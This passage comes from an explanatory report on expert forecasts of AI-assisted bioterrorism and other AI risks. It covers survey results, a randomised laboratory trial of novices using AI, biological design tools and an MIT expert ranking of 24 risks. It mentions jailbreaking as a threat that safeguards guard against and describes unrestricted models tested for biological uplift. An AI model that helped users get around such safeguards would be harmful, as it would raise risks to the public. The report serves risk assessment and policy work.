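| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The typical reviewer's high estimate of the current risk, 1%, exceeds the central estimate for the AI scenario, 0.6%. Reviewers' uncertainty about the current risk was therefore larger than the increase they expected from AI. They also disagreed so much about several components of the overall estimate that some of their ranges didn't overlap.

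The reviewers' central estimates were similar to Righetti's, but this is only weak support for Righetti's estimates because the reviewers had read the reasoning and numbers behind them first. The disagreement that remained is more informative, because the reviewers had all read the same material and could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's.

### Reasons for high and low forecasts

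Many of the eleven reviewers' reasons for a low baseline concerned motives. Four thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to become violent extremists, for example because they tend to earn more. Another noted that most past bioterrorists were not trying to kill 10,000 people, and one expected the experience of COVID-19 to put people off biological weapons. Other reasons were that a virus made in a laboratory still has to be turned into a weapon, and that even a deadly virus may not spread widely.

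Reviewers with higher estimates replied that scientists may be more prone to radicalisation than Righetti assumed. Two disputed the claim that technical education protects against it, and one thought cuts to American science funding might be making scientists angrier.

They disagreed about the effect of AI. One expected AI to be a stronger catalyst than most people think, and another expected attempts to increase among all groups, particularly people with only a bachelor's degree in science. Sceptics answered that money, equipment and supplies would still limit what an individual could do. One did not believe that AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems.

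Someone who thinks that almost nobody wants to cause an epidemic should give a low baseline, but could still accept that AI would make one five times more likely. Anyone who thinks that practical obstacles would remain should reject the fivefold increase, whatever their baseline. A better virology test could help with the disagreement about AI's effect, but it wouldn't measure how many people want to kill on this scale.

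In the AI scenario of Righetti's model, the number of people who could make a virus rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. The risk rises more slowly because most of the newly capable people have less training, and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to try than biologists with a doctorate. The risk would rise even less without the further assumption that more people will try once AI has improved their chances.

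Many of the experts Righetti interviewed compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. No single obstacle stops every attacker, and removing one doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. But if AI weakens several at once, the effects multiply. The increase in risk is very hard to estimate because small errors about each obstacle multiply too.

### What safeguards could achieve

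Williams and colleagues also asked experts to assume that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and then to estimate how much two sets of safeguards would help. Under the first, AI companies would have to protect the most advanced models against jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, and keep the models' weights private. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Under the second, major economies would require companies that make custom DNA and similar molecules to check their customers and screen orders for suspicious requests.

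In the 50% scenario, the median forecast was 1.25% without these measures and 0.4% with all of them. The safeguards removed about nine tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. They also brought the risk close to the baseline in the 10% scenario.

Experts may have expected so much from combining the two sets of measures because they work at different stages. An attacker might be unable to get dangerous advice from an AI system, and one who got it would still have to obtain materials. But the 0.4% figure depends on the safeguards working reasonably well in practice. Biosecurity specialists may also be inclined to think well of screening because they have long recommended it.

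Neither condition fully held when the study appeared. TIME reported in July 2025 that the law did not require companies to screen orders. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends a universal requirement covering private orders and including customer checks.

Keeping weights private may be harder. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models with public weights. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both scored above the average human baseline of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. An average human is an easier standard than the best of five teams, and OpenAI's private o3 model still scored higher. Yet open models have kept improving rapidly, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone can adapt them in private, beyond the reach of regulators. A rule that covers only the most advanced models would delay public access to a dangerous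 ability only until open models caught up.

The 0.4% figure is therefore a forecast of what good policy could achieve. Anyone using it as an estimate of current risk would have to show that companies and governments had put the safeguards in place.

### A result that came years early

Most participants expected AI to match the best team of virologists only after 2030. After the survey, Williams and colleagues worked with SecureBio to test human teams and AI systems, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, two to four months after the participants made their forecasts. AI had probably also reached another threshold in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

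Experts and superforecasters both made this large error. In the 2022 tournament, both groups had similarly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. Biologists had little reason to follow each new AI model closely, and models were improving so quickly that even a slightly outdated impression could be badly wrong. Nobody had yet measured how well the five teams of virologists would do, so some participants may also have overestimated them, even if they judged AI correctly.

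The error in predicting when AI would pass a test casts less doubt on the conditional forecasts of what would follow if it did. Those forecasts require knowledge of laboratories, terrorism and epidemics, which are closer to what these experts study than AI is.

But it does undermine the baseline. Suppose that a forecaster gave AI a 5% chance of passing the test by early 2026, a 0.3% risk overall and a 1.5% risk if it passed. The risk if AI failed, *x*, must then satisfy:

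0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × *x* = 0.3%

This gives *x* = 0.24%, so the forecaster thought passing would multiply the risk by about six. The overall figure was close to 0.24% only because the forecaster thought a pass was very unlikely.

### Is the current risk 1.5%?

AI has passed the test, which could be taken as a reason to replace 0.3% with 1.5%. TIME came close to this reading in July 2025, when it reported that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier. Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, was more cautious, saying that near-term AI "could meaningfully increase the risk".

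The main argument for the higher figure is that forecasters who gave 1.5% if AI passed should normally accept that figure now that it has. AI also passed about a year earlier than the scenario assumed, which leaves more time for misuse before the end of 2028.

AI companies were becoming more worried at about the same time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the evidence on whether AI increases biological risk. The essay *how to solve ai biosecurity* summarises the paper's conclusion as that current systems posed no immediate risk, and contrasts it with OpenAI's warning in April 2025 that its models were approaching the ability to substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism. A month later, Anthropic published a trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons by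 a factor of 2.53, enough for the company to activate stronger safeguards. These warnings carry some weight because the companies can test models without their usual restrictions, but neither includes a probability of an epidemic.

However, consistency requires forecasters to adopt their conditional forecast as their current one only if they have learned nothing else relevant. Participants who imagined AI beating top virologists by early 2026 probably also imagined that AI had advanced quickly in other ways, including at helping beginners in a laboratory. If AI turned out to be excellent at written questions but much less useful in the laboratory, the forecast should rise by less. Peppin and colleagues make the related argument that measuring biological risk requires a sound account of how AI would contribute to harm as well as a reliable test.

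Forecasts made after o3's result are the most direct evidence against 1.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute began work on its next survey in August 2025, four months after o3 had matched the virologists. Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a slightly broader event, because an outbreak also counted if it caused $1 trillion in damage. Their median forecast was 0.3%, but it should have been near 1.5% if they had known about o3's result and shared the earlier panel's view of what it meant. The median fell slightly after they learned the results of a laboratory trial.

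These were different people, and some may not have heard about o3's result. The mix of experts and superforecasters is unlikely to explain the low figure, because both groups had given similar answers in the earlier study. A more plausible explanation is that people overestimate how much a single development will change their minds. If people are asked in a survey to imagine an AI system that beats virologists, they concentrate on that fact, but once it happens they also notice everything that has stayed the same.

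It therefore seems wrong to present 1.5% as experts' current estimate of the risk. It is also too early to dismiss that figure, since the later panel may have been slow to recognise what AI can do, as the earlier one was. It will probably be a long time before events show which figure is more accurate. Ten years without an epidemic would be only 1.13 times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.3% as at 1.5%, and it would take about 190 years without one for the evidence to favour the lower figure by ten to one. Asking the original participants again, as the Forecasting Research Institute told TIME it planned to do, would be quicker and would at least show whether they had raised their estimates as much as they predicted.

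## 2025 and 2026: a laboratory trial tests the biology forecasts

One assumption behind the epidemic forecasts is that AI helps untrained people do laboratory work, and an experiment can test it. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest such experiment up to then. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the 77 people in its second survey to predict them.

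### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Seventy-six could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Because participants were assigned at random, a large difference between the groups would almost certainly be due to AI.

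Participants spent four hours a day for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but had to work out the methods and materials themselves. Three core tasks resembled the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was harmless and couldn't reproduce by itself. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

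| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the trial's main measure. Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, compared with four of the 77 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

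So few novices succeeded that almost any effect remains possible except a very large one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut novices' chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, between 2% and 17% would succeed with it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

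Other measures favoured AI, though mostly by small margins. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks and grew cells about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI managed to grow cells, compared with 63% of those without. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons, so chance could have produced it. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after learning how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

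Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* attributes the mismatch between the single tasks and the main result partly to luck, since one or two participants could change the main result. Participants who succeeded at one task also tended to succeed at the others. If success at each task had been unrelated, only about 1% of the internet group and 2% of the AI group would have completed all three. Both groups did much better than that, partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt the virus, and probably also because a few able people did well at everything. The main comparison therefore depends on nine people.

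### What the forecasters had predicted

Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These were their median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

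The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The forecast for the internet group was fairly close. If the true success rate were 12%, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. The forecast for the AI group was clearly too high. At a true rate of 27%, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed about once in a million trials, and even at the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

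Superforecasters came closest on both numbers, but that is limited evidence that they understand the subject better. None of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the answers to see how much the ranking depended on who took part, the groups kept the same order in just over three quarters of the resamples. Forecasters who tend to give low numbers will also do well in a single trial if the result happens to be low. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected slow change, which helped their accuracy on climate technology but hurt it on AI.

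The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, but they may have judged the effect of AI best. Their predicted increase from 30% to 40% means that AI makes success a third more likely. Hong and colleagues' combined analysis gives almost the same increase for the core tasks, a factor of 1.32, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The match could easily be a coincidence, because there were only 17 virologists and the estimate is so uncertain. But it suggests that the virologists' main mistake was to overestimate beginners, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn.

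### How the result changed estimates of the risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's outcome. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

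A small revision is reasonable even after a big surprise, because AI-assisted novices are only one possible cause of such an outbreak, and the trial provides little information about the others. A forecaster who had attributed a third of the 0.3% to novices with AI, for example, would still be left with 0.2% after dismissing that danger completely.

Parry and colleagues also asked their panel to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, found that AI helped more. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median risk would roughly double, to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%. The institute's earlier panel gave a close figure, 1.25%, for a similar scenario in which AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus. But the earlier panel had given 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a written test. The later panel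 apparently would not give a figure that high unless about half of novices succeeded in a laboratory.

Most of the forecasters didn't expect this soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts just after learning that they had overestimated AI, and they may have overcorrected.

### Good test scores, little practical help

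The institute's earlier panel expected AI to take years longer than it did to match the best virologists on the test, while the later panel overestimated how much practical help AI would give. These opposite errors are compatible because the test and the trial measure different things.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems and employs one of the trial's senior authors, notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But those questions contain the relevant observations, in technical terms. A beginner whose cells have died has to notice what matters, describe it to the AI, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. Hong and colleagues found signs that participants struggled with these steps. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, its members found AI less helpful at the end of the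 trial than near the beginning, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. More practice with chatbots may not fully solve this, since heavier users of AI were not significantly better at growing cells.

AI makes a much larger difference when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered biology questions 4.16 times as accurately as novices without it. They also outscored experts with internet access on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so even on a computer, novices did not make full use of the models' abilities.

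A later analysis suggests that lack of manual skill explains less of the trial's result than it first seemed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how staff at SecureBio and the research institute RAND read participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on a planning step in the DNA task that needs no manual skill. According to the trial's original records, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step had chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the hands-on work. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

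The models had often given bad advice. The 41% figure probably overestimates how well the whole group would have done with good advice, because some of the people who were misled would probably have failed anyway, and those who planned correctly may have been more capable in general. Still, better models can correct this problem even if beginners' manual skills don't improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

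Experts disagree about how much protection manual skill provides. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people use the term "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down, for skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, but that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. In their view, only expert judgement of this latter kind is a serious barrier, and biosecurity specialists rely too much on the difficulty of manual techniques.

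The trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected sterile technique to be difficult without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks. However, very few people managed all three core tasks, even with a laboratory and every material supplied. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, but might also take much longer than eight weeks.

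### Other evidence up to late 2026

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. AI companies released four leading models while it was in progress. METR recommends running such trials about twice a year. Active Site intends to repeat its trial, but no repeat seems to have appeared by late 2026, so newer evidence comes mostly from narrower tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute is more worried about novices than the trial would suggest. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that AI makes non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. It also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first finding fits the evidence that AI helps most with written work. The second shows that AI helped only if similar people do worse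 without it, and a few novices in Active Site's trial succeeded with the internet alone.

Models also have trouble with scientific judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, much as the models in the novice studies had more knowledge than their users got from them.

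AI companies now publish their own judgements, which are a kind of expert assessment, though the companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. If the first judgement is right, novices can get considerably more help than they did in mid-2025. But that judgement describes what the model could do without its safeguards, and does not predict that anyone will use it this way.

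Tests with experts in November 2026 support the second judgement. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for the next version, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original an idea was. At OpenAI, two specialists in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from an unrestricted GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways. Their finding agrees with Anthropic's, though two people are a very small panel.

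### Biological design tools

Biosecurity specialists worry about biological design tools as well as chatbots. These tools are AI models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. They predict the shape of a protein, propose new proteins or genetic sequences, or estimate what a mutation will do. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, is the best known.

Some specialists consider these tools a separate danger because they could make the worst possible attack worse. A chatbot mainly helps less skilled people do what experts can already do, while a design tool might help an expert make a pathogen that does not exist in nature. Evolution changes pathogens a little at a time, so it is a poor guide to how harmful a designed one could be. The people interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* doubt that even the best virologists could create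 such a pathogen with current tools. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, isn't sure how far away that ability is and finds the uncertainty very worrying.

Another reason for concern is that most design tools are open source, so their developers cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded them. Transformer cites work by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found that tools with more potential for misuse were no less openly available than harmless ones. Access could become more restricted if the best tools come to depend on private data. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes companies using proprietary datasets to get round a shortage of training data, and one of them, Isomorphic Labs, has kept its data and methods private.

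For now, the tools are hard for outsiders to use. The journalist who wrote the Transformer article has a doctorate in neuroscience and still struggled to make sense of AlphaFold's results. General-purpose AI agents may remove that difficulty by running the tools and explaining the output. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly do some design work alone, which would let more people use the tools and let experts test many more designs. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* found that agents could use protein design tools effectively but not consistently. If agents become reliable, the distinction between the dangers of chatbots and those of design tools will matter much less.

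Other specialists think that skill, materials and motive will remain the main limits. Someone with a design still has to obtain the materials, make the agent and find out whether it works as predicted. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that people with the skills to make a biological weapon don't necessarily want to use one. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological sciences every year, yet attacks are still extremely rare. Batalis and Manheim think most useful precautions, such as screening orders for custom DNA, have little to do with AI.

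This disagreement is partly about timing and partly about who the attacker would be. Someone who pictures an untrained loner will see a design tool as nearly useless without years of laboratory practice. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers, who already have that practice and might lack only a better design. Active Site's trial can't settle the disagreement, because it tested beginners on established procedures. METR considers trials with teams of experts essential, but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at something new is hard to define.

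The specialists quoted here did not give probabilities for design tools. The Forecasting Research Institute's best-known conditional forecasts don't cover these tools either, because they depend on a language model's score on a virology test or on how many novices succeed in a laboratory. A comparable forecast for design tools would need its own condition, such as a tool producing designs that work as predicted in laboratory tests. Forecasters would also have to estimate how many people could turn such a design into a pathogen, which is what these specialists disagree about most.

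## Late 2025: 272 experts compare 24 risks

The epidemic forecasts cover a single danger, so they don't show whether it deserves more attention than fraud, propaganda or hacking. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues from the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in Australia had 272 experts rate 24 risks from AI on a common scale. The team published the results in June 2026.

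### The panel

The researchers invited 826 people by emailing a list of conference attendees, authors and referrals, and by asking participants to nominate colleagues. Of those invited, 163 (20%) took part. The other 109 panellists, about 40% of the panel, apparently came through a public sign-up form or the team's professional networks. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk, and most had both.

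The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe, and only two people were in Africa. Most worked at universities or other research organisations. Twelve worked in government and nine at leading AI companies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says the panel included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes and risk specialists from financial firms. Few panellists were likely to have seen secret intelligence about attacks. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the analysis.

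Eighty-four experts claimed the expertise needed to rate the severity of weapons and cyberattacks, compared with 96 for disinformation and 93 for fraud. The average panellist claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks, so many were probably generalists in AI risk rather than specialists in malware or virology.

### Five levels of harm

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. An expert who gave 5 points to "negligible", 15 to "minor", 35 to "substantial", 25 to "severe" and 20 to "catastrophic" thought a catastrophe 20% likely. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, that expert's average severity would be 3.4.

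The scale described ten kinds of harm at each level, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Worse injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
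| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

MIT FutureTech told experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that any of those harms reached. A catastrophe could therefore mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or an intangible harm to a whole civilisation, such as a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust.

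Six experts tested the survey, thinking aloud as they answered. Saeri and colleagues then raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

### The chances of catastrophe

The main scenario, "business as usual", assumes that organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In this scenario, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The last column assumes that organisations and governments also make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

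| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

Only "weapons and cyberattacks" is limited to misuse. It covers people who use AI to write malware, develop weapons or cause mass harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or misalignment, and "competitive dynamics" covers races that lead developers or states to release unsafe systems. "False information" means falsehoods that AI produces or spreads inadvertently, so its 12.8% estimate does not cover disinformation.

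The study has two other misuse categories. One is disinformation, surveillance and influence, and the other is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Neither was among the five most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues show the exact chances of catastrophe for these two only in a chart, but approximate ranges can be worked out from their text. With mitigations, both chances must be between 5% and 10%, because all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and only five others stayed above 10%. Mitigations seem to have lowered both by no more than about 8 percentage points, since the largest reductions were for other risks. Without mitigations, each chance was therefore at most about 18%.

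The confidence intervals show how much the averages might change with another sample of similar experts. The half-point difference between dangerous capabilities and weapons is far too small to matter. The 8-point difference between weapons and false information is more convincing, since chance would produce one that large only about 4% of the time if different people had rated the two risks. But the intervals don't show whether the experts are right, and Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated estimates of how often such events happen.

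Weapons and false information had almost the same average severity (3.49 and 3.44). The experts evidently thought false information was less likely than weapons to cause a catastrophe, but more likely to cause serious harm short of one.

### What mitigations would change

With mitigations, the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks falls from 21% to 12%, a reduction of about 43%. The reduction is about 58% for competitive dynamics and 39% for power centralisation.

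Risks that started high had the largest reductions in percentage points. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find these risks easier to reduce, that some measures may already be under way, or that high estimates have more room to fall. The proportional reductions give little sign that experts consider weapons and cyberattacks unusually easy to reduce.

Experts may also have imagined different policies. The researchers kept the description of mitigations short because they feared that naming a specific budget would influence the answers. One expert might have pictured better staff training, and another mandatory testing of every powerful model. The epidemic forecasters considered specific safeguards, which they expected to remove about 90% of the risk AI had added. It is unclear whether the later panel was more pessimistic about safeguards or had weaker ones in mind. It was also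 judging a much broader category of risk.

In written comments, experts explained why much of the risk would remain. One expected cyberattacks by states and others to be "a permanent fixture". Another compared them to earthquakes, which people can't prevent but can prepare for. This expert expected attackers and defenders to both have AI, and new kinds of attack to still succeed, but thought prepared organisations would detect them and rebuild more often. An expert on false information doubted that governments would act against falsehoods that help keep them in power.

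### The experts' greatest concerns

When the whole panel chose its three greatest concerns from the full list, these were the most common choices:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

"Loss of consensus reality" means that personalised misinformation leaves people without shared facts. Just over a quarter of the panel chose weapons and cyberattacks, the top-ranked risk. The order of the next few risks means little, because the counts for power centralisation and disinformation differ by only about four people.

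Disinformation came third here although it was not among the five most severe risks, while competitive dynamics and false information dropped out of the top five. Saeri and colleagues suggest this may be because people worry most about well-known risks outside their own field, or because they care about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

The scale may have contributed in another way, because it is inconsistent about disinformation. In the column for harm to democracy, election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns count as "minor", the same level as a loss of up to $1 million. In the column for harmful content, nationwide disinformation is an example of "severe" harm. Experts who followed the instructions should have used the higher level, but at least one wrote that they used the democracy column because it seemed the most relevant. An expert who did this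 would have had to rate election interference as minor even if they considered it a top concern.

### Reasons for the misuse ratings

Saeri and colleagues published three to five of the panellists' written comments for each risk, choosing ones that were clear, specific and representative. The selection shows how some experts reasoned but not how many agreed with them.

Experts who commented on weapons and cyberattacks wrote mostly about hacking. One had noticed in security tests that AI was making it easier for criminals and fraudsters to get started. Another pointed out that AI agents already beat people in hacking competitions, and expected that if recent trends continue, agents will be able to overcome any currently solvable digital security challenge by 2030. A third worried about charities, citing a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed the data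 of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

Biological weapons hardly appear in these comments, so the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks may mostly reflect fear of hacking, although the few published comments aren't enough to establish that. Biological weapons do come up under dangerous capabilities, where one expert feared that AI would help novices make existing weapons and help specialists create new ones. Another thought that the developers of specialised biology models were primarily responsible for preventing this.

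Experts who commented on disinformation described different dangers. One argued that AI-assisted influence operations in Russia and Ukraine had already led to deaths, and so gave almost no weight to the two lowest levels of harm. Another imagined people falling in love with chatbots that a company or foreign state then uses to extract secrets from them or change their opinions. A third worried about the US government using AI to monitor its employees.

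The arguments for rating fraud highly were mainly about financial losses. One expert thought that losses were already enormous and would grow as scammers gained access to stolen data and realistic live video. Another described how criminals could cause physical harm by manipulating someone with privileged access to a hospital, power grid or water system, but put the chance of severe harm at only 5%.

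Few of the published comments on misuse explain why someone would give a low rating, which is a significant omission because Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophes were. The most sceptical comment comes from an expert on false information, who thought that ordinary media already mislead so many people that AI can add only limited harm. Simon and Altay make a similar argument about elections.

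### Whom the experts hold responsible

Experts also rated how responsible seven groups were for addressing each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the risks, and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) received them for most. AI users and the wider public mostly received 2 or 3, although experts considered them the most vulnerable.

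Supporters of this view argued that developers make the design choices that affect everyone else. One expert compared developers to social media platforms, which can do more about misinformation than the individuals who share it. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, argues in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that competition gives companies and governments little incentive to slow down or invest enough in safety, so laws and treaties may be necessary.

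Some panellists disagreed. One considered the organisations that deploy AI primarily responsible for preventing cyberattacks, because they run the networks, hold the access keys and respond to incidents. Another gave governance bodies a low responsibility rating for fraud, arguing that judges aren't responsible for crimes and that a regulator's job is to make other people act.

The argument about judges is partly about what "responsible" means. Saeri and colleagues used a single rating to cover who ought to lead, who has the skills and resources, and who contributes to the harm. A regulator, for example, may have a duty to prevent fraud it did nothing to cause. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate these meanings.

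The seven groups also don't include a separate one for criminals or hostile states, so a fraudster who uses a chatbot would count as an AI user, along with millions of honest customers. The question was about who should address the risk, so the low rating for users doesn't mean that experts excuse people who misuse AI.

The panel also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy. It rated the information sector and national security as the most vulnerable overall, and finance as highly vulnerable to fraud. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes AI as a "severe threat" to national security, finance and information technology. The ratings are weaker evidence of a threat than this description suggests, because they measure how exposed and sensitive a sector is but not the chance of an attack.

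### Why 18 risks of 10% don't add up to 85%

Suppose that 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

The calculation is wrong for this study because the 18 risks are not independent. If a terrorist used a hastily released AI system to make a weapon, the attack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure. If the 18 categories described only four independent disasters, each with a 10% chance, the combined chance would be 34%, and if they all described the same disaster, it would be 10%.

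The highest rating in the study is 21.5%. Anyone who accepts that rating must put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 21.5% or more, but the study doesn't show how much more.

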